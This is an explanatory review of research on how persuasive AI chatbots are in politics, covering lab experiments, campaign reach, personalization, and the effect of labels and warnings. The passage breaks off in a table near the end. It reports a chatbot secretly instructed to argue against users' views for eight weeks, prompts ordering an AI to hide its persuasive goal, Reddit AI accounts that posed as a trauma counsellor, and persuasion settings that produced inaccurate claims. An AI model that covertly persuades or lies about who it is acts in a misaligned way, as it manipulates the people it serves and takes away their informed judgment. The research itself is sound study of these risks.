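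David Rand, who worked on both the election experiments and the larger British ones, suggests that Americans moved less because they had already heard so much about both candidates. The countries differ in other ways, but two other results fit his explanation. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that people who knew less about politics were easier to persuade, and that the largest shift was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelics. If Rand is right, chatbots sway voters more in a referendum on an unfamiliar question than in a long presidential race.

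According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, these shifts rarely changed how Americans planned to vote. People seem to switch sides more easily on policy questions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) counted how many people supported a policy after a conversation. When chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, support was 20 percentage points higher than in a control group. A campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 points.

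The chatbots also did better than advertising when they argued against a higher minimum wage, by 13.6 points to about 6. That comparison is less reliable because the video failed to display, so the researchers adjusted a result from an earlier experiment and used that instead. Both comparisons were also between one conversation and one advertisement. The median conversation had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot, so the result doesn't mean that AI is more persuasive per minute.

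In a November 2025 follow-up with 6,157 people, Chen and colleagues tested Grok 4 again alongside three newer models, each arguing against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at about 19 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 16, Gemini 3 at 15 and Grok 4 at 12. The estimates overlap, but Claude models also came first and Grok last, on average, in the earlier experiment. Every model was better at increasing support for the two policies than at reducing it. This may be because the models argue the liberal side more effectively, or because people who began on the conservative side were easier to persuade.

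### AI against human persuaders

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against people who had a strong incentive to win. Their four experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten British policy positions.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect on views (points) | AI's lead (points) |
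|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after training | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a UK fundraising firm | 6.9 | 5.9 |

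The first experiment compared AI with laypeople and debaters. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI was still more persuasive than the debaters on average, and it was especially good at winning over people who initially opposed the position. Of these people, 48 percent supported the position after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the human group. Some people might have changed their answers anyway when asked twice, but that wouldn't explain the gap between AI and humans.

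For the second experiment, the researchers gave returning debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but they weren't significantly more persuasive than before.

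The researchers then limited the AI to messages of roughly human length, written at human speed. Normally it answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With these limits, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between the AI and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. So the AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write in the time available.

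The rules of the experiment may have exaggerated this lead. Nobody could paste text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaign volunteer with a file of prepared answers could send much more information than these debaters did. All the persuaders were also strangers to their partners and had to type, so we can't tell from the results how AI would compare with a friend or a family doctor, or with a human who could speak.

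In the third experiment, AI also beat canvassers who had a median experience of about 10,000 conversations. In the fourth, 18 canvassers from the same firm tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had raised more than £800,000. They increased the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while the AI increased it by 21 pence. This is evidence that AI can change what people do with real money, but it is much easier to give away part of a £1 bonus than to sign up for a monthly donation.

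### Whether more facts explain the effect

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuades well because it can quickly supply many relevant factual claims. In their 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when they slowed it down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how well the AI understood them.

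Several explanations would fit this pattern. Each additional claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one.

The most persuasive settings also tended to produce the least accurate claims. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated the models' claims with an AI fact-checker, which they tested against professional fact-checkers, and found 81 percent accurate overall. But when they told the newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. They estimate that a model combining the most persuasive settings would move people by 16 points on average, and people who disagreed at the start by 26 points, and that about 30 percent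 of its claims would be inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. In 404 Media, Rand attributes the false claims to a model eventually running out of true facts when it has to keep producing more.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that more facts don't always help. They gave their models the same information-focused instruction that had worked in the 2025 British experiments, and on average it made no difference. It seemed to help Claude and Grok slightly, but it cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 percentage points to 11. They also had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how much people were persuaded, while urging them to act, for example by calling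 their state representative, had the strongest. That relationship may be misleading, because a chatbot might suggest a phone call only after the person has begun to agree.

The slowed-down AI is the best evidence that volume matters, because the researchers randomly assigned people to talk to it. But the restriction changed the length and timing of messages as well as the number of claims, so it can't show that the claims themselves persuaded people. Plenty of relevant information may help, while explicit instructions to produce facts may make some models argue less well.

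### Changing minds and getting people to act

The result of a vote depends on who turns out as well as on what people think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions about issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing required participants to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 13 and 20 percentage points compared with neutral ones.

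The strategies that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, with a gain of 16 percentage points. Letting the AI combine all the strategies produced the most signatures, with a gain of 24 points. Across the different versions of the AI, how much people felt they had learned closely tracked changes in opinion, but not signing.

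All eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, which left little variation for anything to correlate with. The results therefore don't show that opinions have no effect on actions. They are better evidence that people can be moved to act without learning much.

Most of the change in opinion came from people who hadn't supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. A campaign might therefore change the result of a referendum by getting its own supporters to vote. Counter-arguments would do little to reverse that effect, because these voters already believed in the cause. But voting takes more effort than signing an online petition, so a chatbot might have a smaller effect on turnout than on signatures.

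### What personal data adds

Personalization can make arguments more persuasive only if people differ in which arguments persuade them most. Suppose argument A moves half the population by 10 points and the other half by 6, while argument B does the reverse. If a campaign uses argument A on everyone, it moves people by 8 points on average. If demographic data lets it choose the better argument for 60 percent of people, the average rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 points. If it could choose the better argument for everyone, the average would be 10. A conversation long enough to include both arguments would also present everyone with the better one, without any personal data.

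The measured gain from personalization is about as small as in this example. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods. One put participants' initial opinions and reasons in the model's instructions. The other two used this information and nine demographic and political details in training. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

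A smaller experiment suggests, by contrast, that personalization makes AI more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterward were 81 percent higher than in debates with a person who didn't have them. When GPT-4 lacked the details, the odds were 22 percent higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. The same information did not detectably help human debaters.

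The 81 percent figure is imprecise: the data are compatible with anything from 26 to 161 percent. The format may also have made personal data unusually useful, because the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. A debater with so little space has to choose its argument carefully, while a chatbot that makes dozens of claims can address many possible concerns without knowing which one a person has. This difference could reconcile the two results, but testing that would require an experiment that varied both message length and access to personal data.

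In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) compared generic and personalized messages in two experiments with a total of 3,681 Americans. GPT-4 argued about immigration or about teachers' political views in the classroom. Every approach moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and messages based on a participant's traits and beliefs did no better than generic ones. The experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points but would probably have missed a gain of half a point. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Hackenburg and Margetts that found little benefit from personalized AI messages.

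Personality may be more useful than demographics for tailoring messages. According to *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found in 2024 that AI-written political advertisements were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality, although the effects on individuals were small. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes 2024 experiments by Matz and colleagues in which messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles made them more willing to pay for something or donate. A campaign would first have to learn people's personalities, perhaps by inferring them from their online posts or likes.

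The harm from wrong guesses about recipients can outweigh the gain from personalization. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic donation appeals with ones written for the recipient and ones written for a different kind of person. Correctly personalized appeals beat generic ones in only one of two experiments, while mismatched appeals did worse than generic ones in both. In the example of the two arguments, personalizing with 60 percent accuracy would bring no gain if each wrong guess moved people by about 5 points instead of 6.

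### Answering a person's own reasons

Studies of personalization may disagree partly because they test different things. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) points out that some give the AI demographic details, while others give it people's stated political preferences. The AI can only guess from demographic details why someone opposes a new local tax. But if that person says in conversation that they don't trust the council to spend the money well, the AI can answer that objection without knowing their age or job.

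Even without personal data, the AI in those experiments could respond to whatever participants typed. The 0.43-point gain therefore measures only what advance information about participants adds to a conversation that already adapts to them.

Comparing a conversation with a fixed message comes closer to measuring the effect of answering people's own reasons. In the 2025 British experiments, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved them by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation by 3.6 more. But a conversation also contains more text and more claims, so answering people's reasons may explain only part of the difference. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for six-turn conversations over a single message.

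Researchers asked 584 people who believed less in a conspiracy theory after talking to an AI what had persuaded them. Most mentioned tailored facts, evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned the AI's trustworthiness or expertise (*Just the Facts*, 2026). People don't always know what changed their minds, but Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the conversations they analysed. Opinions moved more when the chatbot responded directly to what people had said, and less when it tried to rebut them.

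Researchers could separate the effect of the claims' relevance from the effect of their number by giving everyone the same number of claims but having half the participants receive answers to someone else's reasons. If relevance matters more, denying campaigns personal data would do little to weaken their chatbots, because people reveal their reasons as soon as they start to argue.

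## How often AI persuasion reaches people in everyday use

The participants in these experiments argued with a chatbot because researchers paid them to. A campaign has to get people to listen, which has so far been harder than convincing them. In an eight-week experiment with a chatbot that secretly argued for one side, four in ten participants never encountered its arguments. The chatbot moved opinion about a tenth as far as a single open conversation did.

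### Receiving a message and accepting it

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) distinguishes receiving a message, which means noticing and understanding it, from accepting it. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they have.

People who follow the news closely come across most campaign messages, but they reject more of what they hear because they already know many of the arguments and can tell when a message conflicts with their values. People who ignore politics would be easier to convince, but they rarely hear the messages.

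The table shows how this could work for a hypothetical campaign.

| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it, if received | Persuaded | Persuaded if everyone received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 30% | 3% | 30% |
| Medium | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 5% |

The campaign has most success with people who pay moderate attention. If it reached everyone, the least attentive would change their minds most. A survey experiment resembles that case because it delivers the message to every participant. If the three groups were equally large, the message would persuade 18 percent of people in the experiment, compared with about 6 percent in the real campaign.

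### What ordinary campaigns achieve

Human campaigners also persuade few people in practice. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, on methods such as door-to-door canvassing, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. Contact long before a general election could also change minds, but the change had faded by election day.

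Low reach doesn't fully explain why political advertising has small effects. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising* (2020), Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential race to 34,000 people. The advertisements still moved participants' ratings of the candidates by only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or a little over 1 point on a 0 to 100 scale. Chatbots moved ratings by 2 to 3 points on the 0 to 100 scale in the 2024 presidential race.

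A chatbot's advantage is therefore useful to a campaign if it can get voters to talk to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues combined the effects they measured in 2025 with the cost of getting people's attention, and estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But they judged that ordinary methods were much easier to expand. A campaign can reach a larger audience by buying more advertising, but it has no comparable way to buy a million chatbot conversations.

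Some campaigns tried to start these conversations by text message before the 2026 midterm elections. In one case that Tadepalli describes, only 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied to a campaign's chatbot, and 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, out of 100,000 targeted voters, 1,700 would reply and at most 340 would stay that long. Even if the chatbot moved all 1,700 by 10 points, average opinion among the 100,000 would shift by only 0.17 points. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

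### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

A chatbot that people already use for other things wouldn't have to find an audience for persuasion, and could introduce it into conversations about something else. To test this, Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search and voice features like commercial products, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to join. About 4,400 enrolled. They could import their preferences from their usual AI, and they spent four weeks getting used to the service before the experiment began.

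The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 used a version of the chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Another 1,106 used the chatbot without these instructions. The remaining 632 did too, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

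The covert chatbot could mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The researchers chose the subject to make persuasion easy, because few Americans have firm opinions about it and a chatbot can bring it up when answering everyday questions about jobs, taxes or automation.

The chatbot still mentioned the policy in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and after five weeks two-thirds of the group had not come across it. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and put suggested economic topics on the home page. These changes raised the share who had encountered the policy to 60 percent by the end, which the researchers estimate would otherwise have taken 11 more weeks. Participants may also have used the chatbot more than they would have on their own, because they earned $4 for each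 week with at least ten conversations.

The table compares the covert campaign with the single open conversation. The last two rows show how much more likely people were to describe the chatbot in the way listed than people who had used a neutral one.

| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
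| Change on the five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the sentences naming the policy, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| "Trying to persuade me" | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |
| "Biased" | 0.12 standard deviations | 1.28 standard deviations |

Weekly surveys during the eight weeks gave no clear sign that the covert effect was building up.

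Both models could persuade people. In a separate test with 1,000 people, one open conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other. Similar covert instructions also worked better when the subject was certain to come up. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly portrayed it favourably to some of them. Those people's views moved by 0.17 standard deviations.

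Low reach explains part of the small effect. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard it argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only these people, their average change was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the covert message also had less effect on the people it reached. A brief remark in a conversation about something else gives people much less to think about than a full argument.

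Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. People who had the open conversation answered questions immediately afterwards, while many of the covert remarks were days or weeks old by the final survey. Velez and colleagues looked separately at people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to make its argument within the previous 24 hours. Among those who heard the argument, the estimated effect was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. These people were not a random sample, so the estimate is only suggestive.

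More exposure did not seem to make the chatbot more persuasive. The researchers used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded. This is weak evidence against an effect of repetition, because the groups differed by only about one short remark per person and the margin of error was wide enough to include an extra effect as large as the average effect.

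Some users in the covert group noticed that something was wrong. The group was slightly more likely to call the service biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it less during the experiment, but they were earning money for their conversations. A company that tried the same thing might lose customers, and arguing more forcefully would make its intentions more obvious. A model trained to predict people's preferences rated the covert replies higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages.

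Velez and colleagues give reasons their study might overstate or understate persuasion in everyday use. They expect smaller effects in a high-profile election or on a more polarized issue, and they think their payments and home-page suggestions created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. But they deliberately restrained the chatbot and did not train it to persuade. A determined company could also feed its chatbot biased sources. Participants had used the service for only a month beforehand, and they knew they might encounter persuasive information, which could have put them on guard.

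An effect this small can still matter in a close vote. The experiment estimated a shift of 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. That range includes shifts several times larger than the 0.4 points that would have reversed Moldova's referendum.

### Who has seen real influence operations

Influence operations on social media have also had trouble reaching people, especially those who didn't already agree with them. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election* (2023), Gregory Eady, Tom Paskhalis and colleagues measured who saw the agency's posts by linking survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to the accounts they followed.

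One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to the Russian accounts. Exposure was concentrated among people who identified strongly as Republicans, most of whom were likely to vote for Donald Trump anyway. Even in the last month of the campaign, participants' feeds contained about 25 times as many posts from national news media, and nine times as many from politicians, as from the Russian accounts. Eady and colleagues detected no effect on opinions or voting, but a survey of this size could miss a small effect.

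AI makes a propaganda operation more productive but doesn't necessarily give it a larger audience. Morgan Wack, Carl Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, studied DCWeekly, a website linked to Russia that began using OpenAI's technology to write articles in 2023. It then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and Americans who read samples found the newer ones no less credible. But these readers saw the articles only because researchers showed them, and we can't tell from the extra output how many people came across the site.

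OpenAI's reports describe covert operations with very small audiences. According to Tadepalli, the first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, the reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught, and one that blended in with ordinary users would be less likely to be caught.

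### What the missing effects show

Researchers disagree about why AI persuasion is so much weaker outside experiments. Simon believes the main obstacle is attention, in which case AI may be very persuasive but people seldom pay attention to its arguments. Tadepalli concludes more broadly that success at a narrow task in an experiment may be weak evidence of success at messier real-world tasks, in persuasion or in other fields.

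Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This comparison can't detect a moderate effect. If the Republican spending advantage of about $150 million had persuaded voters at $100 each, Chen and colleagues' estimate for ordinary methods, it would have won over 1.5 million people. That is a little over 1 percent of a typical midterm electorate, and a four-point polling error in the other direction could easily hide it. The advertisements also have little in common with the conversations in the experiments, because a video can't answer a viewer's objections,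 even if it was made with AI. The low reply rate to campaign chatbots is better evidence for Tadepalli's view.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) rates AI as more persuasive than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional. Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments in which AI beats experts, but is only moderately confident. Linch and Simon disagree partly because they define persuasion differently. Linch includes capturing attention, building relationships and shaping what whole groups believe, so someone who argues well but cannot get people to listen counts as a poor persuader. Simon treats getting attention as a separate problem, so the two can agree on most of the facts and still rate AI differently.

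The Reddit experiment on r/changemyview helps separate how well AI persuades from how often it reaches people, because the forum's members had asked for counterarguments. Linch reports that the AI accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, where hired raters judged written arguments of the same kind. The two tests measured different things, and the Reddit accounts lied about who they were, such as by posing as a trauma counsellor. Still, AI seems to have been persuasive outside a laboratory when people wanted to hear an argument.

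If professional canvassers and advertisers have almost no effect on general elections, a similar result for AI doesn't show that it is less skilled than they are. The eight-week experiment suggests instead that AI had few chances to persuade people and too little time in each to make a proper case. Both obstacles would shrink if people began asking chatbots political questions on their own initiative.

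### Whether reach will grow

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and 42 percent of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). For most of 2026, users rarely asked about politics. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations with Claude in April and May, about as much as home furnishing. Only 3 percent of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

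Elections raise these numbers. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later, and estimated that a primary increased the share of political conversations by about 20 percent. The general election had a far larger effect. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude in late September were about elections or voting, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts the share on Election Day at more than 5 percent. This roughly tenfold increase over six weeks came just before people voted, when a persuasive effect would have had almost no time to fade.

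The share of conversations about a topic also understates the share of people who have them. Suppose someone has 50 conversations in a month, and each has an independent 0.51 percent chance of being about an election. The chance of at least one such conversation is then about 23 percent. The true figure is probably lower, because these conversations are concentrated among people interested in politics. Velez and colleagues point out that these people's opinions also tend to be the hardest to change.

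That reassurance is weaker for contests that voters know little about. In late September only about one conversation in 10,000 included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for, and most people still wanted information rather than advice as the election approached. But Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures. These voters have sought out the message, and many have no firm opinion that would help them resist it. Political interest leads them to the chatbot but hasn't taught them much about the contest, so Zaller's two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, no longer work against each other.

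A small number of such voters could decide a minor race. Suppose 10 percent of the voters in a judicial election ask a chatbot whom to choose, and would otherwise have split evenly between two candidates. If the chatbot recommends the same candidate to all of them and 80 percent vote for that candidate, the candidate's share of the total vote rises by 3 percentage points. If it gives different recommendations to people with different values, most of the effect cancels out.

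Some biases would not cancel out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a California voter who was overwhelmed by 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidate best matched his values. It also reports a warning that current chatbots probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Campaign strategists have started publishing more material in formats that chatbots pick up easily, such as bullet points. A campaign can therefore benefit from a chatbot's reach without persuading anyone to talk to a campaign chatbot, and a company that steered its own chatbot would already have that reach.

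Personal agents, which are AI assistants that can carry out tasks and contact their users unprompted, could also increase reach. The eight-week experiment gives some idea of what this might do, since the suggested topics and news stories nearly doubled the share of people who encountered basic income in three weeks. If an agent raised the policy with every user in the same brief way, the estimated effect would be about 0.07 standard deviations, twice what the researchers measured. To come close to the effect of the open conversation, the agent would probably have to argue at length, and people recognized that kind of persuasion far more readily.

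## Whether people recognize and discount an AI persuader

The third premise of the optimistic argument is that people discount persuaders they recognize. The evidence on AI supports this only in part. Telling people that they are talking to an AI barely changes how much it persuades them, but warning them that it is trying to persuade them has roughly halved its effect in political conversations. Few people notice a careful persuader on their own, so most would need that warning.

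### Persuasion knowledge and inoculation

The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright set out the theory of persuasion knowledge in 1994. Over a lifetime, people learn how advertisers, salespeople and politicians try to influence them. When they recognize an attempt, they draw on this knowledge and may doubt the message, argue back or walk away.

Inoculation warns people in advance that someone will try to change their minds. It often also lets them practise on a weak version of the argument or trick, much as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened virus.

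The protection that recognition gives a group depends on how many people recognize the attempt and how strongly they react. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 10 points, and recognizing its purpose halves the effect. The average shift is 5 points if everyone recognizes it, but 9 points if only one person in five does.

People might learn three separate things about an AI persuader: that it is an AI, that its operator intends it to persuade, and that it is biased. A recipe chatbot is an AI but isn't meant to persuade. Another chatbot may openly argue for a position that happens to be right, and a third may be biased without anyone intending it.

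### Learning that the speaker is an AI

Labeling an argument as AI-written has made little difference to how much it persuades people. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans, who read an AI-written argument about a little-discussed policy, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The arguments shifted people's views by almost 10 points on average. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it. Older people, however, responded less favorably to arguments labeled as AI-written than to those labeled as human-written.

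Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a notice the week before the rule took effect. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because AI had persuaded people on them in earlier experiments. The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without a notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent label before and during the chat.

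The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, at least 98 percent knew that they had talked with an AI, and nearly 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

People object to AI persuaders in principle. In an earlier study, *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. People in both countries found contact by an AI less acceptable than contact by a human, and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds. People who disapprove of an AI persuader can still find its arguments convincing.

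People may even be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with an AI that argued against their view. The researchers told some of them that the AI was another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and moved further toward its position. Many people assume that an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it.

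Reason reports a similar pattern in the 2025 debates between people and GPT-4, where participants agreed more with opponents they believed were AI. This evidence is weaker because participants guessed whether their opponent was an AI, and an unusually good argument might have led them to guess that it was.

These findings don't necessarily contradict the experiments on labels. Tomaino compared an AI with an apparent human, while almost everyone in the UK experiment knew they faced an AI, whether or not it was labeled. Gallegos and colleagues did compare an AI with a human, but their participants read a fixed message instead of having a conversation. Still, the effect may not extend to subjects people care about more than exercise. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a study of conspiracy beliefs in which conversations worked about equally well whether people thought their partner was an AI or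 a human.

### Learning that it means to persuade

A third group in the UK experiment saw the AI label along with the chatbot's instructions. These included the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and an order to hide its goal. This group's views moved by only 6.3 points.

The people in this group argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not detectably angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so they hadn't stopped taking part. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

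All participants had already read that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so the disclosure halved the effect among people who already had a strong hint about its purpose. The order to hide the goal may have alarmed them more than the goal itself, but they saw all the instructions together, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

A much vaguer warning also worked. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked with an AI about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Beforehand, some read a short paragraph explaining that AI models make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48 percent, with a margin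 of error from 37 to 60 percent.

In the second experiment, some people also read which way the AI would argue, but this added no detectable protection. They could presumably tell once the conversation began.

The warnings may have blocked more than half of the actual persuasion, because some of the measured change was probably drift that a warning can't prevent. People who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever they hear in between. The AI usually argued against people's starting views, so this drift would have looked like persuasion. In absolute terms the benefit was modest, about 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale, because the AI had not moved people very far on many of the questions.

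### Learning that it may be biased

Telling people that an AI is biased seems to matter mainly when they think it is biased against their side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) asked 2,144 Americans about six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as the claim that rent control improves the supply and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried to talk each person out of one claim they believed, under instructions to persuade them without making anything up.

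Before the conversation, one group read nothing. A second read that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the party they opposed. A fourth read the third group's message, along with facts and a photograph that linked OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, to that party.

Without any message, agreement with the false claim fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The general note about bias made no detectable difference. The message about the opposing party made the correction 23 percent less effective, and the version with Altman made it 28 percent less effective. Among people who read the stronger version, 22 percent completely abandoned their false belief, compared with 34 percent of those who read no message. People who read the stronger version wrote more and argued harder, rather than dismissing the chatbot or losing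 interest.

Everything in the messages about Altman was true. He had donated to both Joe Biden's re-election and Donald Trump's inauguration, so the researchers could honestly present the same company as friendly to either party. A campaign could also use selected true facts to discredit a chatbot that gives accurate answers.

The general note about bias had no effect, while Orchinik and Rand's equally general paragraph halved persuasion. This may be because the note described an unintended flaw, while the paragraph raised the possibility that someone had set the AI to manipulate its users. But the experiments also covered different subjects, and people may respond differently when an AI corrects a factual belief than when it argues about values.

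### When the persuader is hidden

In all these experiments, the warning came from researchers who knew what the AI would do. A campaign that wants to hide its purpose won't give that warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure is only as reliable as what the operator reports, and they want disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. A general warning avoids part of this problem, because a school or an election authority could give it without knowing which chatbots are being used to persuade people.

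Few people notice hidden persuasion without help. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from an online catalogue. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted those books in different ways. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were, or zero if they noticed no promotion. The table gives the average score.

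| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
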